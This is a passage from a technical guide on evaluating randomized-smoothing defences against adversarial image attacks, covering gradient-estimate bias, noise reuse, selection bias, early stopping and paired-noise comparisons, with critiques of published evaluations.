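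The two copies from the example show how large the bias can be. Suppose the noise produces a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.01 the other half. The true average probability is 0.455, so the true SmoothAdv loss is 0.79. With m = 1, the estimated loss is either 0.11 or 4.61, which averages to 2.36. This is exactly the average loss, so an attack that draws one fresh sample per step has the wrong objective's gradient in expectation, and taking more steps doesn't correct it. The table gives the expected weight on copies that are still right, relative to copies that are already wrong, calculated from the binomial probabilities of drawing each mixture.

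| Noise samples m | Weight on correct copies relative to wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 9.1 |

Most of the bias comes from draws in which every noisy copy is already misclassified. These draws produce very large but useless gradients. Giving every step the same length limits their effect, but the attack still wastes a step on each such draw. With eight samples, this happens only once in 256 steps.

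### An unbiased gradient that is too noisy

Salman and colleagues also tried an estimator without this bias. Maximising −log of the average probability is the same as minimising the average probability, so the attacker can drop the logarithm. A result known as Stein's lemma then gives the gradient of the average probability as the expected value of

F(x + δ + ε) × ε/σ²,

where F is the network's probability for the correct class. If noise in some direction tends to go with a high probability for the correct class, then moving the image that way would raise the average, and the attacker moves it the other way. The estimate is unbiased for every m. It needs only the network's outputs, which saves time and memory, and it still works when F is replaced by a plain right-or-wrong vote. In principle, then, it can attack the hard classifier directly.

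Salman and colleagues found this attack quite weak in practice and suspected that the variance of the estimate was too high. The linear example supports this explanation. For the clean image, with σ = 0.5, p = 0.977 and 3,072 pixel values, the true gradient of p has length 0.11. A single sample's estimate has length about 110, nearly all of it in directions unrelated to the boundary. Averaging 128 samples reduces the error to about 10, which is still 90 times the length of the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take about a million samples. Subtracting p from every vote lowers this to about 23,000, and doesn't bias the estimate because the noise averages to zero. If the attacker can instead differentiate a linear network, a single noisy copy gives the exact direction, since the gradient points the same way everywhere.

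### New noise at every step, or the same noise throughout

An attacker can draw m new noise samples at every step, or draw them once and keep them for the whole attack. Cohen and colleagues redrew the noise. Salman and colleagues kept it when they generated images for training, on the intuition that this stabilises the attack. Keeping the noise makes the loss a fixed function of the image, so the attacker can tell whether the last step helped, whereas with new noise the loss may rise or fall because the samples changed.

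The drawback of kept noise is that the attack can adapt to those samples. Suppose that in the linear example each noisy copy's gradient has a shared part of length 1, which points at the boundary, and a part of length 10 that is specific to its noise and doesn't change as the image moves. Averaging the gradients of 16 copies reduces the noise-specific part to 10/√16 = 2.5. The attacker may use a perturbation of size 1.5 and takes 20 steps of the length that Salman and colleagues use.

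When the attacker keeps the same noise, every step goes in the same, mostly useless direction. The final perturbation moves the image only 0.56 towards the boundary, which is 1.0 away, so the ideal classifier stays correct. With new noise at each step, the parts of the steps that are specific to their noise samples largely cancel, and the image moves 1.1 towards the boundary and crosses it. Both attacks run the network 320 times, but the first uses only 16 noise samples while the second uses 320. The attacker who kept the noise would also see a large rise in the loss on those 16 noisy copies and could easily think the attack had worked, which is one reason to score it on fresh noise.

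Redrawing the noise reduces this random error but not the bias from a small m. For a classifier that draws fresh noise, a reasonable default is therefore to both redraw at every step and use many samples per step.

In experiments on purification defences, Liu and Wei found that the angle between the attack's direction and the best one determined how much of the measured robustness came from randomness. They argue that EOT can't remove this difficulty, because the best direction depends heavily on the noise the defence happens to use. In their survey of DiffPure results on CIFAR-10, the original evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%, and later researchers got 46.84% using PGD with EOT and full gradients. An attack that controlled the noise reduced it to 16.8%.

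Robustness under fixed noise is too strict a standard for a classifier that votes with fresh noise, though Liu and Wei regard only the robustness that remains under fixed noise as genuine. In the striped example under fixed-seed smoothing, an attacker who knew the noise could change the vote at a point where the ideal classifier was provably safe. So the drop from 70.64% to 46.84% reflects a better attack on the same defence, while the drop to 16.8% also depends on giving the attacker knowledge of the noise, which a user of fresh noise would withhold.

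### How many noise samples the attack needs

Salman and colleagues introduced the SmoothAdv attack and tested it on the CIFAR-10 models that Cohen and colleagues had trained. They ran 20 steps of PGD with m, the number of noise samples, set to 1, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 128, and plotted the remaining accuracy at each perturbation size. With one sample, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier without noise. As m increased, the attack grew stronger and the remaining accuracy fell closer to the certified accuracy. They saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 samples.

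Noise moves an image much farther than the attack does, which makes the failure at m = 1 less surprising. At σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at an ℓ2 distance of about 28 from the original, while the attack moves the image by about 1. A gradient computed at one noisy copy may therefore be a poor guide to the gradients at others, whereas ordinary PGD at least computes its gradient at the centre of the noise distribution.

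The plateau at 128 samples applies to these models and to 20-step attacks. More steps, or more samples and more steps together, might have lowered accuracy further. The attack was still strong enough to show that the models Salman and colleagues trained with SmoothAdv were more robust than Cohen and colleagues' models, because the SmoothAdv models' certified accuracy was higher than the other models' accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, models trained with more samples (a larger m) also tended to have higher certified accuracy.

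Measured accuracy also depends on n, the number of votes the classifier takes. With m fixed at 128, Salman and colleagues found that accuracy rose as n increased, because PREDICT abstained less often and they counted abstentions as failures. Maho and colleagues found that accuracy fell as n increased, because their black-box attacks relied on the classifier's answers, which more votes make more reliable. A paper that reports only one of m and n omits a setting that affects its measured accuracy.

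Later attacks exploit other parts of the defence. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* assumes that the attacker knows σ, and uses certified radii to decide how far to move. While the classifier is still correct with certified radius R, no perturbation smaller than R can change its answer, so the attack can skip them. Once the image is misclassified, any move within the new certified radius keeps the answer wrong, so the attack can safely move back towards the original. In the linear example, an attack that overshoots to 1.5 has a certified radius of 0.5 there, so it can move back almost to 1.0, the smallest size that works, in one step.

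Some defences also combine randomness with an operation that blocks gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an attack on a classifier that applies random preprocessing and combines several predictions with an operator called CrossMax. Direct optimisation had trouble converging. The successful attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average, used 100 noise samples per gradient and many steps, and then transferred the resulting images to the real defence. SmoothAdv similarly replaces the vote with an average of probabilities.

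### What an attack that ignores the smoothing hides

An adaptive attack takes the noise and the vote into account. Many evaluations instead build the attack against an unsmoothed model and transfer the resulting images to the smoothed one. The smoothed classifier may withstand these images only because their perturbations were unsuited to it.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, compared the two kinds of attack on models that answer questions about images. The attacks targeted the confidence score attached to each answer. The attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255 but had to leave the answer the same. In the smoothing experiments, the score came from a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is right. The researchers measured how far an attack could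 move the score and how well the score still separated right answers from wrong ones. They measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

These are their results for the model LLaVA-OneVision on GQA, a set of questions about images:

| Noise level σ | Score movement, transferred | Score movement, noise-aware | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, noise-aware |
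|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.079 | 0.361 | 0.836 | 0.728 | 0.176 |
| 0.16 | 0.019 | 0.361 | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |

Smoothing gave very little protection against the noise-aware attack, which used EOT. The transferred attack made smoothing look effective, and more so when the noise was doubled, but the noise-aware attack moved the score equally far at both noise levels. At σ = 0.16, it moved the score 19 times as far as the transferred attack, and the score then ranked wrong answers above right ones most of the time. Across all five smoothed settings tested, the noise-aware attack moved the score between 2.3 and 19.2 times as far as the transferred one and left an AUROC between 0.10 and 0.20, compared with 0.143 under attack without smoothing.

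They ran the noise-aware attack on only two of their four models, and don't extend the conclusion to the others. The experiment also concerns a confidence score rather than a vote over classes. The attack was large, since changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 12. With 100,000 votes at σ = 0.16, CERTIFY can certify a radius of at most about 0.6, assuming the noise is in the same pixel units. The collapse therefore doesn't contradict the theory of smoothing, but it does show how much a transferred attack can overestimate the robustness of the same defence on the same images.

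*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also reports a weaker and a stronger attack on a defence that chooses a noise level for each image. The weaker attack targets only the base classifier. The stronger one uses knowledge of the smoothing and of the component that chooses the noise level. Reporting both is good practice, but the stronger attack also ran for 500 iterations instead of 200, so a difference between their results can't be attributed to the extra knowledge alone.

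Other recent work has no adaptive test. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* relies on transferred attacks. Smoothing reduced their success rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points on one dataset and 3.6 on another. Accuracy under attack was up to 30 points above the certified accuracy, which the paper interprets as a sign that its certificates, based on 200 votes, are conservative. The certificates may be conservative, but a weak attack would also produce this gap.

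*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo et al., 2026) tests a detector that votes over 50 randomly altered versions of a program's features. It uses three kinds of test: random noise on the features, code rewriting that preserves the program's behavior (using the tool PyMetaEngine), and random corruption of the raw bytes. For the byte test, the paper applies smoothing to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's bytes directly. At 40% corruption, the smoothed version was 94.8% accurate and the ordinary one 65.5%.

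None of the tests described searches for a change that would defeat the smoothed detector. The feature noise resembles the noise used in training. The rewriting tool hardly worked even against the unprotected detector, which still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware. Byte corruption made the ordinary MalConv catch more malware, the opposite of what an attacker wants. Its detection rate rose from 99.3% on clean files to 100% at 40% corruption, and its accuracy fell because it also flagged harmless programs.

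These results show that the smoothed detector tolerates random damage. An adaptive test would start from malware, try many permitted rewrites, and keep those that most reduce the average vote for "malware" over fresh random versions of each rewrite. It would not need gradients, so it could be run on the main detector, which is built from decision trees.

### Increasing the effort until accuracy stops falling

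Even an attack with the right objective can stop too early. The usual check is to increase the number of noise samples, steps and random starting points until the measured accuracy stops falling.

Published experiments don't establish one number of samples that is enough in every case. For attacks meant to transfer between defences, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a large gain from one sample to five but only a marginal one from five to ten. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a defence based on random image filters with 5, 10 and 20 samples. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, going from 10 samples to 20 lowered accuracy by only 1.06 points. At 8/255, the same increase lowered accuracy by 6.34 points, and the total drop from 5 samples to 20 was about 19 points. An evaluator who checked convergence only at 1/255 would therefore have used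 too few samples at 8/255.

The number of steps needs the same treatment. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) uses 200 PGD steps with 20 noise samples each, which is ten times as many steps as Salman and colleagues use and about a sixth as many samples. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) finds that accuracy drops only marginally when the attack goes from 100 steps to 1,000, and that multiple random restarts also make little difference. With a randomized classifier, a restart can seem to succeed by luck, just as a repeated query can, so the paper uses the same set of noise vectors throughout each series of attacks on an image. This makes the attempts comparable, but the most successful attack may be fitted to those vectors, so the final score needs to be computed with different noise.

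The length of the finished perturbation is also worth checking. In the example with new noise at every step, the steps partly cancelled, so the perturbation ended up only about 1.3 long when the attacker was allowed 1.5. Longer steps or more noise samples would have fixed this, but doubling the number of steps while halving their length would not.

A plateau in an attack's success shows only that more of the same attack doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 noise samples at each of 20 steps, about eight times the computation of Salman and colleagues' largest attack, but had little success because they maximised the average loss. So an evaluator should also try a different objective and include ordinary PGD on the base classifier, which beat SmoothAdv at m = 1.

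If an attack setting that should be stronger leaves higher accuracy, the attack usually has a fault. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports that DiffPure's developers found that AutoAttack's version for random defences sometimes left higher accuracy than its version for deterministic ones. The paper traced this to code that accepted an image as adversarial after a single wrong answer.

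## Why an attack must be scored on noise it has not seen

An attacker can't observe an image's vote probability, so they estimate it by running the base classifier on noisy copies and keep the images with the lowest estimates. Some of those images are vulnerable, but others got low estimates only because of unlucky noise. If the evaluator scores the attack on the same noise, these unlucky estimates look like weaknesses in the classifier, even though they disappear on fresh noise.

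### The lowest estimate is too low on average

Suppose an attack produces K candidate images, and a noisy copy of the kth image is classified correctly with probability pₖ. The evaluator estimates pₖ by p̂ₖ, the share of correct votes among n noisy copies. If the candidate doesn't depend on the noise in those copies, the estimate is right on average, so E[p̂ₖ] = pₖ.

The lowest estimate is never larger than any particular estimate p̂ₖ. Averaging over the noise therefore gives E[min p̂] ≤ pₖ. This is true for every k, including the most vulnerable candidate, so

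E[min(p̂₁, …, p̂_K)] ≤ min(p₁, …, p_K).

The proof doesn't assume that the estimates are independent, so it also covers candidates that share the same noise. The two sides are equal only if the most vulnerable candidate always has the lowest estimate (or ties for it).

On average, the reported figure is lower than min p, the true vote probability of the best candidate. The evaluator may pick a worse candidate, whose true vote probability is higher than min p, so the figure may underestimate it by even more.

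The inequality is well known in other fields. Operations researchers use it in sample average approximation, which replaces an average over all possible noise with an average over a sample and then optimises. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) used it to judge how far such a solution is from the best possible one. It also implies that decision-makers who pick the option with the best estimated value should expect to be disappointed, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named the optimizer's curse.

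A gradient attack searches a continuous range of images instead of a list. The inequality still holds for the lowest estimate in that range, but the bias can be much larger because the attacker can tailor the image to each noise sample. In the striped example under fixed-seed smoothing, a perturbation fitted to 101 known noise samples left at most 50 correct votes, although the true probability of a correct vote was about 0.95.

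### A hundred candidates that all fail

Suppose an attack produces 100 candidates, each with p = 0.55. The ideal classifier labels all of them correctly, so every candidate is a failed attack. The evaluator takes 100 votes on each. The number of correct votes has mean 55 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 5.0. If the counts are independent, the lowest of the 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, or 42.5 votes, which looks like a clear break.

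With fresh noise, however, a majority of 100 votes is correct about 82% of the time, because the chosen image still has p = 0.55. Ties, which count as failures here, make up about 5 percentage points of the other 18%.

The size of the bias depends on how many candidates and votes there are. The table gives the expected lowest estimate, calculated from the normal approximation, when every candidate has p = 0.55.

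| Candidates | 100 votes each | 1,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.473 | 0.526 | 0.542 |
| 100 | 0.425 | 0.511 | 0.538 |
| 1,000 | 0.389 | 0.499 | 0.534 |

Taking ten times as many votes reduces the bias by a factor of about three, while considering ten times as many candidates increases it by a much smaller factor. An evaluator who can't avoid reusing noise can therefore limit the bias by taking many votes, at least when choosing candidates from a fixed list.

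Candidates that share noise or look alike have correlated estimates, which also reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.75 between every pair, the bias is half as large and the lowest of 100 estimates averages about 0.49, which would still count as a break.

### Stopping at the first wrong answer

Many attacks check after each step or restart whether the classifier is already wrong, and stop if it is. This saves time without distorting the result when the classifier is deterministic, but with a finite-vote classifier, each check is another chance to count a random voting error as a successful attack.

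If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.55, a check of 100 votes finds a wrong or tied majority 18% of the time. With 20 checks, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.817²⁰, or about 98%, even though every check uses fresh noise. The evaluator must therefore also decide in advance how many checks to run, and not stop as soon as one shows a success.

An attacker who can submit the same image 20 times would succeed 98% of the time, but a paper can't report that figure as a measure of robustness to a single query.

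Early stopping can also make a defence look too strong. Recording the stop itself as a success makes measured robustness too low, but scoring the stopped image on fresh noise may make it too high, because the attack stopped when it could have pushed the image further. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* describes this second problem in AutoAttack. The corrected version keeps the candidate with the lowest accuracy over 20 evaluations. This is a sound way to choose an image, but that lowest accuracy is again biased, so the chosen image needs a new score on fresh noise.

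The same error arises when evaluators run several attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose that 50 of 500 test images end at p = 0.55 under every attack, and that the classifier is always right on the other 450. No attack then changes the ideal classifier's answer on any image. Scoring one attack on 100 fresh votes still lowers measured accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, because each of the 50 images passes with a probability of about 0.817. If the evaluator scores ten attacks separately and counts any failure, each of these images fails with probability 1 − 0.817¹⁰ ≈ 87%, and measured accuracy falls by about 8.7 points.

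Reporting the lowest of the ten overall accuracies is less harmful, because luck partly averages out across images. The expected fall in accuracy is then about 2.7 points.

### Attacks fitted to too little noise

An attack that adapts to a few noise samples looks successful on those samples but may fail on others. In the earlier example with 16 stored noise samples, most of each noisy copy's gradient was specific to that copy's noise, and the attack moved the image only 0.56 towards a boundary that was 1.0 away.

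On the 16 noisy copies that guided the attack, however, the noise-specific parts also affect the scores. If the copies start as far from the boundary as in the plain linear example, the attack changes each copy's score by about 4.0. A change of about 1.0 is typically enough to flip a vote, so all 16 votes are wrong. On fresh noise, each vote is still correct about 80% of the time, and a majority of 100 votes is practically always correct.

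The score on fresh noise correctly shows that this attack failed, but the image is not robust. The attacker was allowed a perturbation of 1.5, and one of just over 1.0 in the right direction changes the ideal classifier's answer. Scoring on fresh noise prevents false successes but can't make up for a poor search, so the attack also needs enough noise samples when generating the perturbation.

Results on diffusion purification show how much a stronger attack can lower measured robustness. *ADBM* (2024) attacked the purification defence DiffPure using full gradients, many steps and many noise samples per step. It measured a robustness of 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original evaluation and 51.13% under the best earlier practice. The stronger attack changed several settings at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of noise samples alone.

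### A case where reuse does no harm

In the plain linear example, every noisy copy has a gradient that points straight at the boundary, so an attack of size 0.9 ends at the same image whichever noise the attacker draws. Scoring that image on the noise used to generate it is therefore as valid as scoring it on new noise, and on average 57.9 of 100 votes are correct.

Choosing by score can still introduce a bias. Suppose 20 attacks all end at this image. If the evaluator counts votes on a separate set of 100 noise samples for each attack and keeps the lowest count, that count averages about 49, and the chance of recording at least one success is about 75%. If all 20 attacks share the same 100 noise samples, their counts are identical, and the chance of a recorded success is 6.7%, the correct figure for a single answer.

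Neural networks aren't linear, and the best direction usually changes from one noisy copy to another, so the linear case can't justify reusing the attack's noise for scoring in general. It does show that the score is biased only if the finished image depends on the noise or the evaluator chooses among noisy scores.

### Three pools of noise

A sound procedure uses separate noise to compute the attacks, to choose among them and to score the chosen one. For an attack with R restarts, T steps and maximum size r, it runs as follows:

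```
for each test image x with true class y:

    candidates = [x]
    repeat R times:
        choose a random starting perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r
        repeat T times:
            draw m new GENERATION noise samples
            use them to compute the gradient of the SmoothAdv loss
            move δ a fixed distance along the gradient
            if ‖δ‖ > r, shrink δ to length r
        add x + δ to candidates

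    draw s SELECTION noise samples
    for each candidate:
        count how many of its s noisy copies f labels as y
    x* = the candidate with the fewest correct votes
    save x*

    draw n SCORING noise samples
    run the finite-vote classifier once on x* with these samples
    record the answer as correct, wrong or abstained

empirical robust accuracy = correct answers / number of test images
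```

The original image is among the candidates because an attacker can leave it unchanged. There is no early stopping. All candidates for an image can share the same selection noise, which makes their counts easier to compare.

Selection noise has to be separate from generation noise, or the evaluator may choose a weaker attack. In the earlier example, one 20-step attack stored its noise and the other drew new noise at every step. On generation noise, the first attack leaves 0 of 16 votes correct and the second leaves about 3 of the 16 from its last step, so the evaluator would choose the first. On unseen noise, however, the probability of a correct vote is about 0.8 after the first attack and 0.42 after the second, so the evaluator would choose the second, which is the attack that works.

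The noise samples used to select an attack candidate can't also be used to score it, because the evaluator picks the candidate with the lowest estimate, and that estimate tends to be too low. Selecting with too few samples weakens the attack but doesn't bias a score computed on fresh noise. If one of ten candidates has p = 0.45 and the others have p = 0.55, independent samples of 100 votes per candidate identify the right one only about two thirds of the time, while 1,000 votes almost always do.

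The extra noise samples take little compute compared with the search. Ten restarts of 20 steps, with 128 noise samples per step, need 25,600 forward and 25,600 backward passes through the network. Choosing among the 11 candidates with 1,000 votes each adds 11,000 forward passes, and scoring with 1,000 votes adds another 1,000.

The three pools must be independent in the code as well as in the experimental design. If a program resets its random number generator to the same seed before the attack and again before the vote, the two may use the same noise. Seeding only once, at the start, avoids this.

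### What the score estimates

Let a(x*) be the probability that the finite-vote classifier answers correctly on the chosen image x*. The evaluator fixes x* before drawing the scoring noise, so the recorded answer is correct with probability a(x*). The share of correct answers over the test set is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average of a(x*), which is how often the finite-vote classifier withstands the chosen attacks. This holds no matter how much the attacks depended on the generation and selection noise.

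The search may miss a perturbation that does more harm than x*, so a score on fresh noise can overestimate worst-case robustness. In expectation, the measured accuracy is at least as high as the finite-vote classifier's accuracy against the worst perturbation for each image. If the noise is reused, the error could be in either direction, because a weak search raises the measured accuracy and reuse lowers it.

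The score also doesn't directly measure the ideal classifier's accuracy. At p = 0.55 the ideal classifier is correct, but scoring with 100 votes gives a failure 18% of the time. With 1,000 votes, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. To estimate the ideal classifier's accuracy, an evaluator can use more scoring votes than the deployed classifier does, provided they choose the number in advance.

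Scoring an attack once means that the evaluator does not pick among several scores. They may average several fresh answers for each image if they planned this in advance. If a disappointing result leads them to improve the attack and run it again, they should draw new scoring noise and report how many versions they tried.

### When the attacker knows the stored noise

If a deployed classifier uses a fixed seed and the attacker knows its stored noise, the evaluator should attack and score on that noise instead of fresh samples. A classifier that misclassifies an image on the stored noise will do so on every call, so the attack's success doesn't depend on a lucky noise draw, and the evaluator can safely stop at the first wrong answer.

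Scoring on fresh noise would not reveal this weakness, as the striped example shows. An evaluator who repeats the test with several seeds has to repeat the whole attack for each seed, not just the scoring. If the attacker doesn't know the stored noise, the evaluator must generate and select attacks using independent noise, and use the stored noise only for scoring.

### How published evaluations handled noise

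Salman and colleagues score their attacks with PREDICT, which always draws new noise. In training, they reuse the attack's noise to make the noisy copies of the finished image that the model learns from. This reuse is legitimate because training doesn't measure robustness. They don't state in the main text whether the attacks used in evaluation redrew the noise at each step.

Published implementations of this attack differ. Microsoft's *predict.py*, an evaluation script from a later repository with similar attack options, draws the attack's noise once per image, runs the attack, and then calls a separate prediction function that uses 100,000 votes by default. The script seeds the random number generator once, at the start. The score is valid if the voting code, which is in another file, draws new noise, as PREDICT requires.

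By default, the script's attack uses one noise sample, the setting at which SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD. If someone turns on the attack without changing this default, the attack will adapt to a single noisy copy of the input. The resulting score will be precise but will probably overestimate the defence's robustness.

Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, includes a version adapted from Salman and colleagues' code. It draws new noise at every step, five samples by default, and returns the last image without scoring candidates or choosing among them. Its documentation gives a default of 40 steps, but the code runs 10. Readers who are told only that a paper used this attack therefore can't tell how many noise samples and steps it used or whether the noise was redrawn.

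*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* measures accuracy by the most common class over 1,000 noisy copies. It does not state how many noise samples the attack used, whether the attack redrew them, or whether the scoring noise was separate. If the two sets of noise simply overlap, so that m of the n scoring votes use noise the attack has seen, those votes can change the share of correct votes by at most m/n. With 1,000 votes, ten reused samples could change the share by up to one percentage point, and 128 could change it by up to 12.8.

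*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) applied smoothing to models that predict a vehicle's path. Because these models output a path instead of a class, the smoothed model averages the predictions from 20 noisy runs. The score is the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths. The bias has the same cause here, but the attacker looks for the highest error, so scoring on reused noise overstates the error. The paper describes a PGD attack that starts from the unperturbed input, but it does not state whether the attack targeted the smoothed model or how the attack noise relates to the scoring noise.

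Some of its results suggest that the attack was poorly suited to the smoothed model. For the prediction model ADAPT on the driving-simulator dataset L-GAP, one heavily smoothed version had an average error of 6.58 metres without an attack and 5.72 metres under the largest attack. The attacker could have caused more error by leaving the input alone. With milder smoothing, the error was 1.51 metres when the attacker could move positions by up to 0.25 metres, and 1.43 metres when the limit was 1 metre. Schumann and colleagues interpret this weaker dependence on attack size as a benefit of smoothing. But an attack computed against the unsmoothed model could produce the same pattern, so the results are weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive attacker.

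By contrast, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) state in *Double Down on Defense* that they scored attacks with fresh noise. They study perceptual hashes, which turn an image into a short code so that a platform can recognise altered copies of known images. Their defence, DualShield, compares many noisy versions of two images and takes a vote on whether they match. It also makes a small protective change to each image before publication. It reduced the average success rate of white-box attacks across eight hashes and three attack sizes from 98.6% to 11.8%.

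Because scoring used fresh noise, reuse didn't inflate the 11.8%, but early stopping may have made it too low. The attack runs for up to 300 steps from each of three random starts and stops after a successful evasion. The noise used for the stopping check is not stated. If the attack checks after every step, it has up to 900 chances to stop on a success that is due to chance. Even a false-success rate of 0.5% per check would make such a stop about 99% likely on an image where the attack would otherwise keep failing. The final vote would then usually count the attack as a failure, even though further steps might have produced a real evasion.

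At the smallest attack size, a Euclidean length of 40, only two of 2,400 attacks succeeded, although the certified radius was about 0.3. The number of votes explains part of this gap, because 5,000 votes at σ = 0.1 can't certify a radius above 0.2993, the average the paper reports for seven of the eight hashes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that current attacks may miss the most vulnerable directions.

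| Evaluation or code | Attack noise samples | Redrawn at each step? | Choice among candidates | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | 1 to 128 | Not stated in the main text for evaluation | Not stated in the main text | PREDICT |
| Microsoft | 1 by default | No | None | Separate call, 100,000 votes by default |
| Torchattacks | 5 by default | Yes | None | Left to the user |
| *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 1,000 votes, separate noise not stated |
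| Schumann and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Average of 20 runs, separate noise not stated |
| Sun and colleagues | Not stated in the protocol | Not stated in the protocol | Three restarts, early stopping | Fresh noise |

### Evidence from diffusion purification

The rule to score attacks on fresh noise is based on the derivation, not on an experiment that measured the bias. The closest experiments come from diffusion purification, to which the same argument applies. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) points out that a purification defence with added Gaussian noise can be seen as a randomized-smoothing classifier.

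Lucas and colleagues compare DiffPure with fresh and with fixed noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* introduces a "Deterministic White-box" setting, which removes the randomness from the attacker's gradients, and concludes that purification models rely on that randomness to avoid the most effective attack directions. Both comparisons measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the noise the classifier will use. Reuse bias is instead the difference between two scores for the same finished attack against a classifier that draws fresh noise.

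An evaluator can measure that difference with little extra work by saving the generation noise and the finished images, then scoring each image on the saved noise and on an equal number of fresh samples. The attack's reuse bias is the difference in the share of correct votes, averaged over the test set. A large bias suggests that the attack has adapted to the generation noise and needs more generation samples.

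## Comparing thresholds on the same noise

Scoring noise must not have been used in the attack, but it can be reused across settings of the classifier. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how accuracy changes when a class needs 62 votes instead of 60. If they draw new noise for each threshold, the difference between the two results includes random variation from both draws. Paired noise, which means using the same samples for both thresholds, cancels much of that variation. Statisticians call this method common random numbers.

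How much the evaluator can reuse depends on which setting they vary. In every row of the table but the last, the attacked image stays the same.

| Setting varied | What stays fixed | What has to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Vote threshold | Noise and stored votes | Nothing |
| Number of votes n | The votes already stored | Only the extra votes |
| Noise level σ | The standard normal draws | The base classifier, on new noisy copies |
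| Perturbation size | The noise samples | The attack and the base classifier |

The vote threshold takes the least computation to vary. If 61 of 100 noisy copies get the correct label, the classifier answers correctly at every threshold up to 61 and abstains above it. To test a smaller number of votes, n, the evaluator reads only the first n stored labels. To compare noise levels, they store standard normal draws z and add 0.25z, 0.5z or 1.0z to the image. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) describes this rescaling for any family of distributions that differ only in scale.

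### How pairing reduces the variance

Let A be 1 if the classifier returns the correct class at the first threshold and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the second threshold. The deviation of A − B from its mean is the deviation of A minus the deviation of B. Squaring this and averaging gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The first two terms depend only on the two settings, but the evaluator controls the third, the covariance. Independent noise makes it zero, while shared noise makes it positive if the draws that help the classifier at one setting also tend to help it at the other.

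For an attacked image with vote probability p = 0.65 and a classifier with 100 votes, the correct class reaches 60 votes in 87.5% of calls and 62 votes in 77.0%. The indicators of these two events, A and B, have variances of 0.1094 and 0.1772, so their difference has a variance of about 0.287 if the two thresholds are tested on independent noise.

With paired noise, any count that reaches 62 also reaches 60. A − B is therefore 1 with probability 0.105, when the count is 60 or 61, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.105 × 0.895 ≈ 0.094. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.0962 and 0.2866 − 2 × 0.0962 ≈ 0.094.

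Pairing thus cuts the variance to about a third. With independent noise, an evaluator would need three times as many such images for the same precision, and two sets of votes on each image instead of one, so about six times as many runs of the base classifier.

### When pairing helps less, or does harm

Glasserman and Yao show that two outputs computed from the same random numbers have nonnegative covariance if neither output falls when a random input rises. Vote thresholds meet this condition because an extra correct vote never turns a correct answer into an abstention.

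They also show that, under mild conditions, the variance of the difference shrinks to zero as the two settings approach each other. In the linear example, the clean image lies 1.0 from the boundary, so a noisy copy gets the wrong label when its draw towards the boundary exceeds 1/σ. Pairing divides the variance of the difference in a single vote by about 4.8 when the noise levels are σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.55, but by only 1.3 when they are σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. The gain may be smaller still if each noise level has its own base classifier, as it usually does when the designer trains the model on noisy images.

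Using the same noise helps only modestly when comparing different numbers of votes. The first 100 votes are a tenth of the 1,000, so the two vote shares have a correlation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32, and pairing reduces the variance of their difference by 18%. The evaluator can do better by splitting all 1,000 labels into ten groups of 100 and averaging the ten answers, as Lucas and colleagues did with their stored labels.

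Pairing can also increase the variance. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports simulations of an ordinary inventory model in which shared random numbers produced a negative correlation. The same can happen when an evaluator compares two attacks on one image. In Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional case, with σ = 1, the base classifier is wrong only within 0.613 of the original input. Suppose one attack moves the input right by 1 and another moves it left by 1. After the first, a vote is wrong when the noise lies between −1.613 and −0.387, and after the second, when it lies between 0.387 and 1.613. Each vote is wrong 29.6% of the time, but no noise sample makes both wrong, so pairing raises the variance of the difference from 0.42 to 0.59.

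An evaluator can detect this by computing the covariance from the stored votes. If it is negative, independent noise would give a more precise comparison.

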